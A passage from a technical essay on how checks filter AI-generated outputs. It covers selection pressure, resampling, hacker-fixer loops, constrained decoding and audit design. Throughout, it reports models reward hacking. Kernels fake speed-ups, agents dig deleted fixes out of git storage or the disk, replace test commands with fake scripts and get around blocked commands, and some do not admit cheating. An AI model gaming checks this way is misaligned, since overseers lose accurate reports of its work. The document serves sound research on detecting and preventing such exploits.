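The output alone often doesn't show whether a fault was deliberate or a mistake. One kernel in SOL-ExecBench recorded its GPU operations so that it could replay them quickly, but the recording left out the kernel's own work, which had gone to a different stream. The first run produced the right answer, but the timed replays did nothing. Lin and colleagues describe this as a sophisticated exploit, but a programmer who misunderstood how the recording worked could make the same mistake. In either case, an agent that tries many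 variants and keeps the fastest would keep this one.

The score bonuses with names like "regulariser" are similarly ambiguous. Karwowski and colleagues describe the names as camouflage, but human modellers use such names for legitimate score terms, so a language model would probably write them even if nobody were checking. Machine code hidden in a text string looks more like evasion, although an agent might do this to use a tool the benchmark doesn't support.

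Researchers could separate the two explanations with an experiment that describes the check to the generator in some prompts but not others, without training on the results. If more outputs exploited the check's gaps when the prompt included the description, selection during the experiment couldn't explain the difference.

Selection can defeat a check that looks good at the start of training. Suppose 2% of a generator's outputs are hacks. The check catches one kind, which makes up 1.8% of outputs, and misses another, which makes up 0.2%, so it catches 90% of hacks. Suppose also that training quickly eliminates the first kind, and that each round doubles the odds of the second kind relative to honest outputs because those hacks score higher. After ten rounds, about two-thirds of outputs are hacks and the check catches none of them, although the check hasn't changed and the generator may have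 no information about it.

Real training is less predictable than this calculation. In the Stan regression runs, the model kept finding hacks with very large rewards but never settled on them.

Selection can also happen without any training. In SOL-ExecBench, each group of agents can build on the accepted kernels from earlier rounds, and the fastest accepted kernel for each task becomes a candidate for the benchmark's baseline. Suppose each task has 100 accepted kernels, including one fake that appears faster than all the genuine ones. Every baseline candidate would then be fake, but a random sample of accepted kernels would make the filter look reliable because only 1% of them are fake. Lin and colleagues have a person review every kernel proposed as a new baseline, which puts the most labor-intensive check where an undetected fake is most likely to be.

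Keeping the tests secret makes evasion harder, because a generator can't tailor its output to inputs it can't access. Secrecy gives much less protection against selection, because training on the tests' verdicts still rewards any output that passes them.

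## What changes as generators become more capable

How many bad outputs a filter ends up accepting depends on the generator as well as the check. Let b be the share of the generator's outputs that are bad, f the chance that a bad output passes, and g the chance that a good one passes. (In the earlier formula for correct flags, f was the share of good outputs flagged, which is 1 − g here.) Of all outputs, a share bf is bad and accepted, and a share (1 − b)g is good and accepted, so

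share of accepted outputs that are bad = bf / (bf + (1 − b)g).

The table applies this to a fairly good check, with f = 0.02 and g = 0.9.

| Outputs that are bad (b) | Accepted outputs that are bad |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 69% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

A better generator has a lower b on the same tasks, so its accepted outputs are more trustworthy even if the check stays the same. But people also give better generators harder tasks, where most attempts may fail again. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, most of the outputs this check accepts are wrong.

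### Resampling until something passes

When attempts are cheap, a user can keep generating until an output passes. This makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't make an accepted output more likely to be good. Let a = (1 − b)g be the chance that a single attempt is good and accepted, and let s = a + bf be the chance that it is accepted at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that N attempts end with a good output with probability

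(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted outputs that are good, and N doesn't affect it. With the same check and b = 0.99, the results are:

| Attempts | At least one is good | User gets a good output | User gets a bad output | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 2% | 97% |
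| 10 | 10% | 8% | 17% | 75% |
| 100 | 63% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 31% | 69% | nearly 0% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this ceiling in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They filtered programs with HumanEval's original tests, then checked those that passed against the larger EvalPlus test suite. The programs that passed the filter were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

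More attempts also made the accepted programs worse on average. Easy tasks yield an accepted program early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where b is close to 1. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm of a bad accepted program as four times the benefit of a good one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. At higher ratios, the best number was sometimes zero, because a weak model's accepted programs did more harm than good.

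Repeating a check doesn't help much if it makes the same mistake each time. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine verdicts raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

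### Why f rises

The ceiling assumes a fixed f, but f depends on the kinds of errors the generator makes. Iyengar measured f for 17 models on HumanEval and found that it rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because a weak model's bad programs often crash or return nonsense, which any test catches, while a strong model's bad programs may fail only on an edge case such as an empty list. The models are old and the tests are weak, but this explanation applies more widely.

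Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but Iyengar measures the share of bad programs that pass (f), while they measure the share of passing programs that are bad. Under the formula, the first share can rise with ability while the second falls. If every good program passes, then for a weak model that is wrong 90% of the time, with f = 1.5%, 12% of accepted programs are bad. For a strong model that is wrong 12% of the time, with f = 31%, only 4% are. But if the strong model moves to tasks where it is wrong 90% of the time and f stays the same, 74% of its accepted programs are bad.

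Recalibration can remove some of this effect for checks that give a score instead of a pass or fail, but not for ordinary test suites, which have no threshold to reset. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) passed a larger Llama model's wrong answers more often than a smaller one's. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only nine did.

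Training or searching against a check raises f further, because it favours the bad outputs that the check misses, such as KernelBench's all-zero softmax. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes a training run in which a model's score on a software benchmark jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump, and the developers traced the increase to an exploit.

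Search has a similar effect without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the solution. Models often took several games to discover it, but then used it almost every time. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between measured and real improvement widened as agents were given more steps to optimise their work.

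A learned exploit may also carry over to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles in which they could override the program that checked their answers. It then tested them on HumanEval, where 5% to 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests appeared to exploit those tests, for example by storing the expected answers. Reinforcement learning increased this behaviour in all the models tested.

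But models differ in how readily they learn to exploit checks. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found that Qwen models learned to use them very slowly unless the prompt asked for hacks. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised reward hacking much more readily. Karwowski and colleagues also trained Qwen models, which may partly explain why the models in their regression runs kept finding hacks without settling on them.

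### Reward-hacking rates across model generations

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 don't show a consistent rise or fall in how often models cheat. The clearest rise is in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026), a study by the coding company Cursor. Its tasks are real bugs that developers have since fixed, so an agent can look up the fix online or in the repository's history. Jain ran each model with and without access to these sources.

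| Model and effort setting | Solved with access | Solved without access | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rises by about 15 points with internet access but by only six without it, so more than half of the apparent progress depends on that access. The gap is an imperfect measure of cheating, because cutting off the internet also removes documentation that an honest programmer would consult. The GPT models show no rise over the same period.

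The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder lists the cheating rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs of GPT-5.4, the margin of error on its rate is about three percentage points, so the differences between the GPT models could be due to chance. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that cheating doesn't clearly rise or fall with capability and depends substantially on how developers train each model.

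The rate also depends on the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol is unremarkable in AISI's tests, but METR (2026) detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model can complete ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counts the cheating attempts.

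Other studies also disagree about whether more capable models hack more or less. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, the older GPT-4o did in 0.9% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in 13.9%. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic report, Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of any model in a test with impossible coding problems, but its rate was still 37.5% in one condition and 20.0% in the other. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites ImpossibleBench as finding more hacking from more capable models, except for Claude models, and *SpecBench* as finding less.

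There is better evidence for a change in kind. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast kernel. The model searched the running program for the answer the scoring system had already calculated, then returned that answer. According to Rogero, by July 2026 OpenAI models were attacking the website Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Rogero also reports that when the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub commands, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

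Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave agents 20 hard tasks from large software projects such as Linux, after removing the later fixes and blocking the network. Nearly every model tested still looked for the answer. Agents typically tried the task honestly first, then searched the repository's history. If that failed, they searched Git's raw storage for deleted changes, and then the rest of the disk. Attempts were rare on the easier problems, so a model can look honest until it gets tasks it can't solve. Gui's most serious category includes commands that honest programmers also use, such as listing the installed packages, so some attempts may have been innocent.

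These rates cover only the cheating that researchers detected, and detection may be getting harder. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A falling rate could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they leave less evidence.

### The hacker-fixer loop

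If generators keep finding new exploits, a filter's designer can try to find them first. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how many existing tests have exploitable gaps. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without solving them and without seeing the code that checked the answers. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). Because they were told to hack the tasks, this figure doesn't show how often models do so unprompted.

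One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, which the test confirmed by running a standard command. One agent replaced the command with a script that printed the three resolutions. Others installed empty packages under the right names or started a fake process. Fixing any one of these gaps would leave the others open, so Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs in a loop:

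1. A *hacker* agent tries to pass the check without solving the task. It has up to three attempts, and the loop ends if all of them fail.
2. A *fixer* agent changes the check to block the exploit.
3. A *solver* agent attempts the task honestly. If its solution passes, the change stays. If not, the loop discards the change and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

The solver is necessary because a fixer could otherwise block every exploit by rejecting everything. The hacker can read the check's source code for most of the process, which helps it find exploits that blind attempts miss. On one kernel task, the reported speed-up was the reference program's running time divided by that of the hacker's program, so the hacker slowed down the reference and scored a speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 blind attempts on that task found this exploit. Fixers can also share repairs between tasks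 that use the same testing code.

Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, served as both hacker and fixer. The researchers then tested the repaired checks against stronger models that could not see the source code.

| Share of attempts that passed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% |
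| KernelBench: honest attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 92% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 65% |

On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, successful attacks fell by 57% and successful honest attempts by 14%. This roughly halved the ratio f/g, and with it the odds that an accepted output is bad. Some of the rejected honest solutions were unusual but valid. In a task about debugging a regression program, a new test compared the program's gradients with a reference, and so rejected solutions that had changed the formula being minimised.

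The KernelBench results needed an extra repair. To save computing time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which never calls load_inline, PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels. The fixers blocked this function along with the exploits. The reference still passed, so the loop didn't detect the mistake, but the final check rejected every honest solution by both models. The figures in the table come from a version that a fixer corrected after the researchers showed it an honest solution that failed.

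Before that correction, the same check accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Opus's. Opus often managed its own connection to Nvidia's matrix library instead of going through PyTorch, and the check broke that connection by running each trial in a new thread. A designer who measured false positives only on Gemini's outputs would have missed most of the problem.

The 0% attack success rate on KernelBench is encouraging but much weaker than a proof. Each of the two models made 49 attacks, and an attack counted only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12 times. If one attack in a thousand succeeded, all 98 would still fail 91% of the time, but a training run with 23,000 attempts would produce about 23 successes. The researchers also collected the kernels once and scored the same ones against each version of the check, so the attackers got no feedback, whereas a generator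 in training learns from every verdict.

The loop's hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended. On Terminal Bench, previously published exploits still worked in 39% of attempts after the repairs, down from 50%. The most successful one, which leaves a program running in the background to replace the test script before grading, worked 87% of the time before the repairs and 73% afterwards.

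### Sound rules under the same pressure

With a sound rule, f is zero for the property the rule guarantees, so no accepted output violates that property, whatever b and g are. A generator can't change this by searching harder, because a soundness proof, such as the one for the safe modelling language, covers every program in the language. But a hacker-fixer loop protects only against the exploits it finds and any others that its repairs happen to block.

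The guarantee holds only if the proof is correct, the checker implements the rule faithfully and the rest of the trusted base works. If any of these fails, f is no longer zero, and training can raise it as it would for a test suite. But designers can concentrate on protecting a small trusted base, whereas with a test suite they have to anticipate every kind of mistake a generator might make.

A strict rule lowers g. If f is zero, a low g doesn't let bad outputs through, but it raises the average number of attempts per accepted output, which is 1/((1 − b)g). If half of a generator's models were good, and the good ones fitted SafeStan as often as existing Stan models do, mechanical rewriting would raise g from 27% to 62% and cut the average attempts per accepted model from 7.4 to 3.2.

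Greater capability could raise or lower g. More capable generators may attempt more ambitious work that a small language can't express, such as hidden Markov models in SafeStan. But they can also rewrite their work to fit the language or supply a proof that an unrestricted program is safe. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show that AI can now do some of the work that made such proofs impractical to require.

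A better generator therefore improves a filter that requires proofs, because it can prove more of its good outputs correct. This raises g, while f stays at zero for the stated property. A fixed test suite doesn't benefit in this way, and the generator's remaining mistakes become harder for it to catch. Larger outputs may also make mistakes harder to catch, but the evidence is slight. Du and colleagues found that KernelBench's inputs miss 17.3% of detectable faults in whole neural networks and 16.9% in smaller tasks.

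Nobody seems to have measured how these pressures balance. None of the studies of cheating across model generations applies both a syntactic rule and a semantic check to the same series of models. Karwowski and colleagues used both kinds of check on the same programs, but the programs came from small Qwen models, not successive generations. A direct comparison would give several generations the same tasks and measure f and g for each kind of check, before and after training against it.

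## Choosing and ordering the checks

A filter can run a fast check on every output and a slow check only on the outputs that the fast one stops. There are two ways to arrange this.

In an *appeals* arrangement, the fast check is a sound rule. Its acceptances are final, but the slow check can still accept outputs that the rule rejects. The Linux system BCF works this way, searching for a proof when the kernel's verifier can't approve a step. In a *screening* arrangement, the fast check looks for warning signs. The slow check examines the flagged outputs, and the rest pass. FrogNano uses rules and language-model judges this way.

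Under appeals, an output passes the first check only if a proof covers it, whereas under screening it passes if nothing looks suspicious. A bad output can therefore get through appeals only if the second check wrongly overturns a correct rejection. Under screening, it can also get through if the first check fails to flag it, and no later stage can then catch it. In both arrangements, a good output is lost only if it fails both checks.

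A sound rule on its own accepts no bad outputs, but allowing appeals to a slower check lets through any bad outputs that check misses. BCF avoids this, barring bugs, because it requires a proof for each appeal.

### The cost on 10,000 outputs

Suppose, for illustration, that a generator writes 10,000 outputs, of which 300 are bad. The rule and the screen each cost 0.1 cents per output, and the expensive check costs 20 cents. The rule rejects every bad output and 38% of the good ones, matching the share of existing Stan models that didn't fit SafeStan. The screen flags 90% of the bad outputs and 10% of the good ones. The expensive check accepts 5% of the bad outputs it examines and rejects 1% of the good ones.

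| Arrangement | Expensive checks | Cost | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0 | $10 | 0 | 3,686 |
| Rule, then appeals | 3,986 | $807 | 15 | 37 |
| Screen, then review | 1,240 | $258 | 44 | 10 |
| Expensive check on everything | 10,000 | $2,000 | 15 | 97 |

Screening costs less than a third as much as appeals but accepts about three times as many bad outputs. Thirty of the 44 bad outputs it accepts never reach the expensive check, so improving that check wouldn't catch them. Appeals let through as many bad outputs as checking everything, because the expensive check examines all 300 either way. This assumes the expensive check is equally accurate on the outputs the rule rejects, which may be optimistic if those are more complicated.

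### When it is cheaper to check everything

In this example, the rule saves about $1,190 per 10,000 outputs compared with running the expensive check on everything. If writing the rule and proving it sound cost $20,000, the rule would pay for itself after about 168,000 outputs. The two large coin-flip runs together produced about 45,000 programs, so running the expensive check on everything would be cheaper for a project of that size.

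Checking everything can also be cheaper if a person has to deal with each rejection. Let k be the price of the rule, r the share of outputs it rejects, c the price of an automatic semantic check, q the share that check rejects, and h the cost of handling one rejection. Then the semantic check is cheaper if

c + qh < k + rh.

Suppose h is $5. The rule rejects 39.9% of outputs, so it costs about $1.99 per output, or $19,940 in total. The semantic check rejects 3.8%, so it costs about $0.39 per output, or $3,910 in total. It would stay cheaper than the rule until its price rose from 20 cents to about $1.80 per output. The screen would cost $6,210 in total, including a person's review of its 1,240 flags.

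If the syntactic rule already exists, the cheapest option is to use all three checks, starting with the least expensive. The semantic check examines only what the rule rejects, and a person examines only what both reject. The total cost is about $2,420.

### The two gates tried on likelihood hacking

Karwowski and colleagues used two filters, or *gates*, in their short coin-flip runs: the lightweight SafeStan checker with its text search, and the GPT-5.2 judge.

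| | SafeStan-aligned gate | GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 12 | 12 |
| Programs requested | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| Programs that ran | 4,550 | 9,203 |
| Flagged | 8 | 5 |
| Penalised | 8 | 3 |

The judge's confidence threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The SafeStan-aligned gate had no such threshold and no appeals. Excluding its five penalties for comments, the two gates flagged similar shares of programs, 0.07% and 0.05%. But they examined different programs from different runs, so this doesn't show that they are equally good at finding hacks. To compare them directly, researchers could run both on the same programs, including known exploits.

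Reading a program can reveal a problem that measuring it would miss. One of the judge's three penalties went to a program with a Potential named "data_structure", which added log(1 + e^(−dn)) to the score, where d is the number of flips. With three flips, and assuming n is at least 1, this adds at most 0.049 nats, just inside the eight-sequence test's tolerance of 0.05, so the test would probably have passed the program. The judge flagged it because of its structure, and a ban on Potential would also have caught it.

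Such a small bonus would hardly have affected training, because the coin-flip experiment did not divide rewards by their spread within each group, as standard GRPO does. The earlier warnings about magnified rewards therefore apply to standard GRPO, not to these runs.

The eight-sequence audits seem to favour the gates. Of the 961 programs from six runs without a gate, 11 were unnormalised, compared with none of the 638 from three runs with a gate.

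If the gates made no difference and the programs were independent, all 11 bad programs would fall in the ungated runs only about 0.4% of the time. But programs from the same run tend to be similar, so it is safer to count runs. If all six ungated runs contained a bad program, the probability that the three clean runs would be the gated ones by chance is 1 in 84, or about 1.2%. If only three of the six did, the probability that all three gated runs would be clean by chance is 24%.

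Even a real difference might not be due to the gates. The gated runs in the table lasted 12 steps, compared with 28 and 29 for the two large ungated runs, so training had less time to reinforce any hacks in the gated runs. The two gates also penalised only 11 programs in total, which is very little pressure on a generator. The audits support an estimate that fewer than about 0.5% of programs in these short gated runs were unnormalised. They don't show which gate works better, or whether the rate would stay low over hundreds of steps. A better control would repeat a gated run with the same prompts and length, and record the gate's verdicts without applying the penalties.

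### Applying a rule while the model writes

A rule can also apply while the model is still writing. A language model writes in *tokens*, short pieces of text, and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Constrained decoding* blocks tokens that would make it impossible to complete a valid program, and the model chooses from the rest. A grammar constraint blocks syntax errors, such as a closing bracket with no opening one. A type constraint also tracks the type of each expression, so it can stop a program from calling a number as a function. For the safe modelling language, a constraint could block a second observation of y and prevent the program from ending until it had observed all its data.

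*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) tested this method on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Type constraints reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and by 52% on MBPP, another set of short exercises. Perfect syntax constraints would have removed only 9% and 5% of the errors. But the share of newly written programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

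Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* that the same constraint made most models worse. Qwen2.5 32B solved 72.3% of HumanEval with the constraint and 82.3% without it. The constraint is incomplete. Its checker rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 programs that a small model wrote and the TypeScript compiler accepted.

For example, the checker doesn't let a program call a function before defining it, although TypeScript does. One model had written "is" and was about to complete the name "isPalindrome", a function it would have defined further down. The constraint blocked that name, so the model wrote "isNaN", an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The finished program had correct types but gave wrong answers.

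The order of the checks probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The 2025 experiment kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the constraint only to regenerate the failures, so the constraint's false positives couldn't affect a program that already worked. The 2026 experiment applied the constraint to every program. Constrained decoding also hides its false positives, because the good program is never written and no one can count or correct the error.

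A complete constraint can help a weak model. Applying a full grammar for TOML, a configuration file format, raised a two-billion-parameter model's share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1%. An 80-billion-parameter model stayed at 62.5%. When Biagiola and colleagues changed the grammar to forbid the optional space before each equals sign, the larger model's score fell to 1.9%, although the ban doesn't limit what a file can express.

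Even a complete grammar doesn't guarantee that an output means the right thing. A TOML file must not define the same key twice, but the grammar can't enforce this. Without constraints, Qwen2.5 32B wrote 102 invalid files in 1,000 attempts, 66 of them because of conflicting keys. With the grammar enforced, 66 of 1,000 files were still invalid.

Some properties can't be checked until the program is finished. In *RefineStat*, 11% of probabilistic programs generated without constraints ran successfully, compared with 21% with a grammar and 50% when the system also checked distributions and their parameters. The system still had to run inference on each finished program to find out whether the results were reliable. None of its validity checks tests whether the likelihood integrates to one. *AGDecode* (2026) notes that syntactic constraints don't cover meaning and that formal verification typically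 needs the complete output.

Constrained decoding also takes engineering work. *Generative Compilation* (2026) explains that developers often have to rewrite a language's rules to apply to partial programs, and that Rust's compiler-related code alone exceeds 600,000 lines. A mistake in the rewritten rules could let invalid programs through, so the decoder becomes part of the trusted base. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) addresses this risk with a formalisation in Lean.

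### Matching the check to the property

A syntactic rule is a good choice if the property follows from how a program is put together. For example, a syntactic rule can check normalisation, because a program is normalised if its parts are normalised and use separate data. Checking that a kernel computes softmax correctly requires tests or a proof, because a kernel in any permitted form can still compute the wrong function.

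The language must also be narrow enough for someone to account for every construct in it, which is feasible for Stan but not for Python. If many good outputs need features outside the language, the rule needs an appeals process or a larger set of trusted components.

A semantic check is preferable when exact evaluation takes little compute. For three coin flips, the check can test all eight sequences, and it accepts honest programs that the syntactic rule would reject. For 20 flips, testing every sequence is impractical, so the rule becomes the better choice even though the property hasn't changed.

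A proof is most useful when people already trust the specification, as with a published file format or a theorem statement that mathematicians have reviewed. Many tasks have no such specification. For open-ended writing tasks, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, use small programs to check exact requirements such as length, and a language model to judge everything else against criteria fixed before any responses exist. Because they average the scores, a response that fails every exact requirement can still earn two-thirds of the full reward when the weights are equal. If a requirement matters for safety, the filter should reject any output that fails it, regardless of its other scores.

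If the verdicts are used in training, soundness matters more, because training can turn a rare false negative into a common one. Speed matters too. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models with different rewards. They report that a reward from static checking worked better overall than one from running tests for three of the models, and cut training time by up to 50% for some. One of the three solved only about one more HumanEval problem with static checking than with tests. Rewarding valid syntax alone was risky, because a model can easily produce valid syntax without solving the task. This reward lowered one model's HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%.

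### Keeping a check out of training

Once a generator trains on a check, its pass rate on that check is no longer good evidence of quality. Biagiola and colleagues trained two models with a reward of 1 for passing the TypeScript constraint's checker and 0 otherwise. On HumanEval, the share of unconstrained programs that passed the checker rose from 72% to 92%. Unit-test scores, which were not part of the reward, fell from 35.7% to 32.8% for the smaller model and from 82.3% to 82.0% for the larger one.

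This is a good reason to reserve some checks for audits, but the reward then can't discourage faults that only those checks detect. Reserving a sound rule has little benefit, since training against it can't produce accepted outputs that violate the property it guarantees. Tests and language-model judges are better candidates because a generator can learn to exploit their gaps. If tests are the only available reward, as for many GPU kernels, a trainer can use some test inputs for the reward and reserve others, aimed at different faults, for the audit.

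An audit is most informative if it fails for different reasons than the check used in training. The eight-sequence test is therefore a good audit of a syntactic rule. For example, SafePyMC can miss a PyMC program that tampers with its own log-probability function, but the eight-sequence test could expose it.

The audit should include outputs that the filter accepted. In the screening example, 8,760 outputs pass without review, and 30 of them are bad. Running the expensive check on a random sample of about 920 accepted outputs would cost $184 and have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad output. It would flag about three bad outputs and nine good ones, so someone would have to examine the flagged outputs before concluding that the screen lets bad ones through. A smaller random sample of rejected outputs would show which good ones the filter is wrongly rejecting.

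An audit can also become less reliable with repeated use. If developers adjust the training after each audit and keep whichever version passes, they select for models that pass it, even though its verdicts are never part of the reward. They can slow this down by running the audit rarely and replacing its test inputs after each use.
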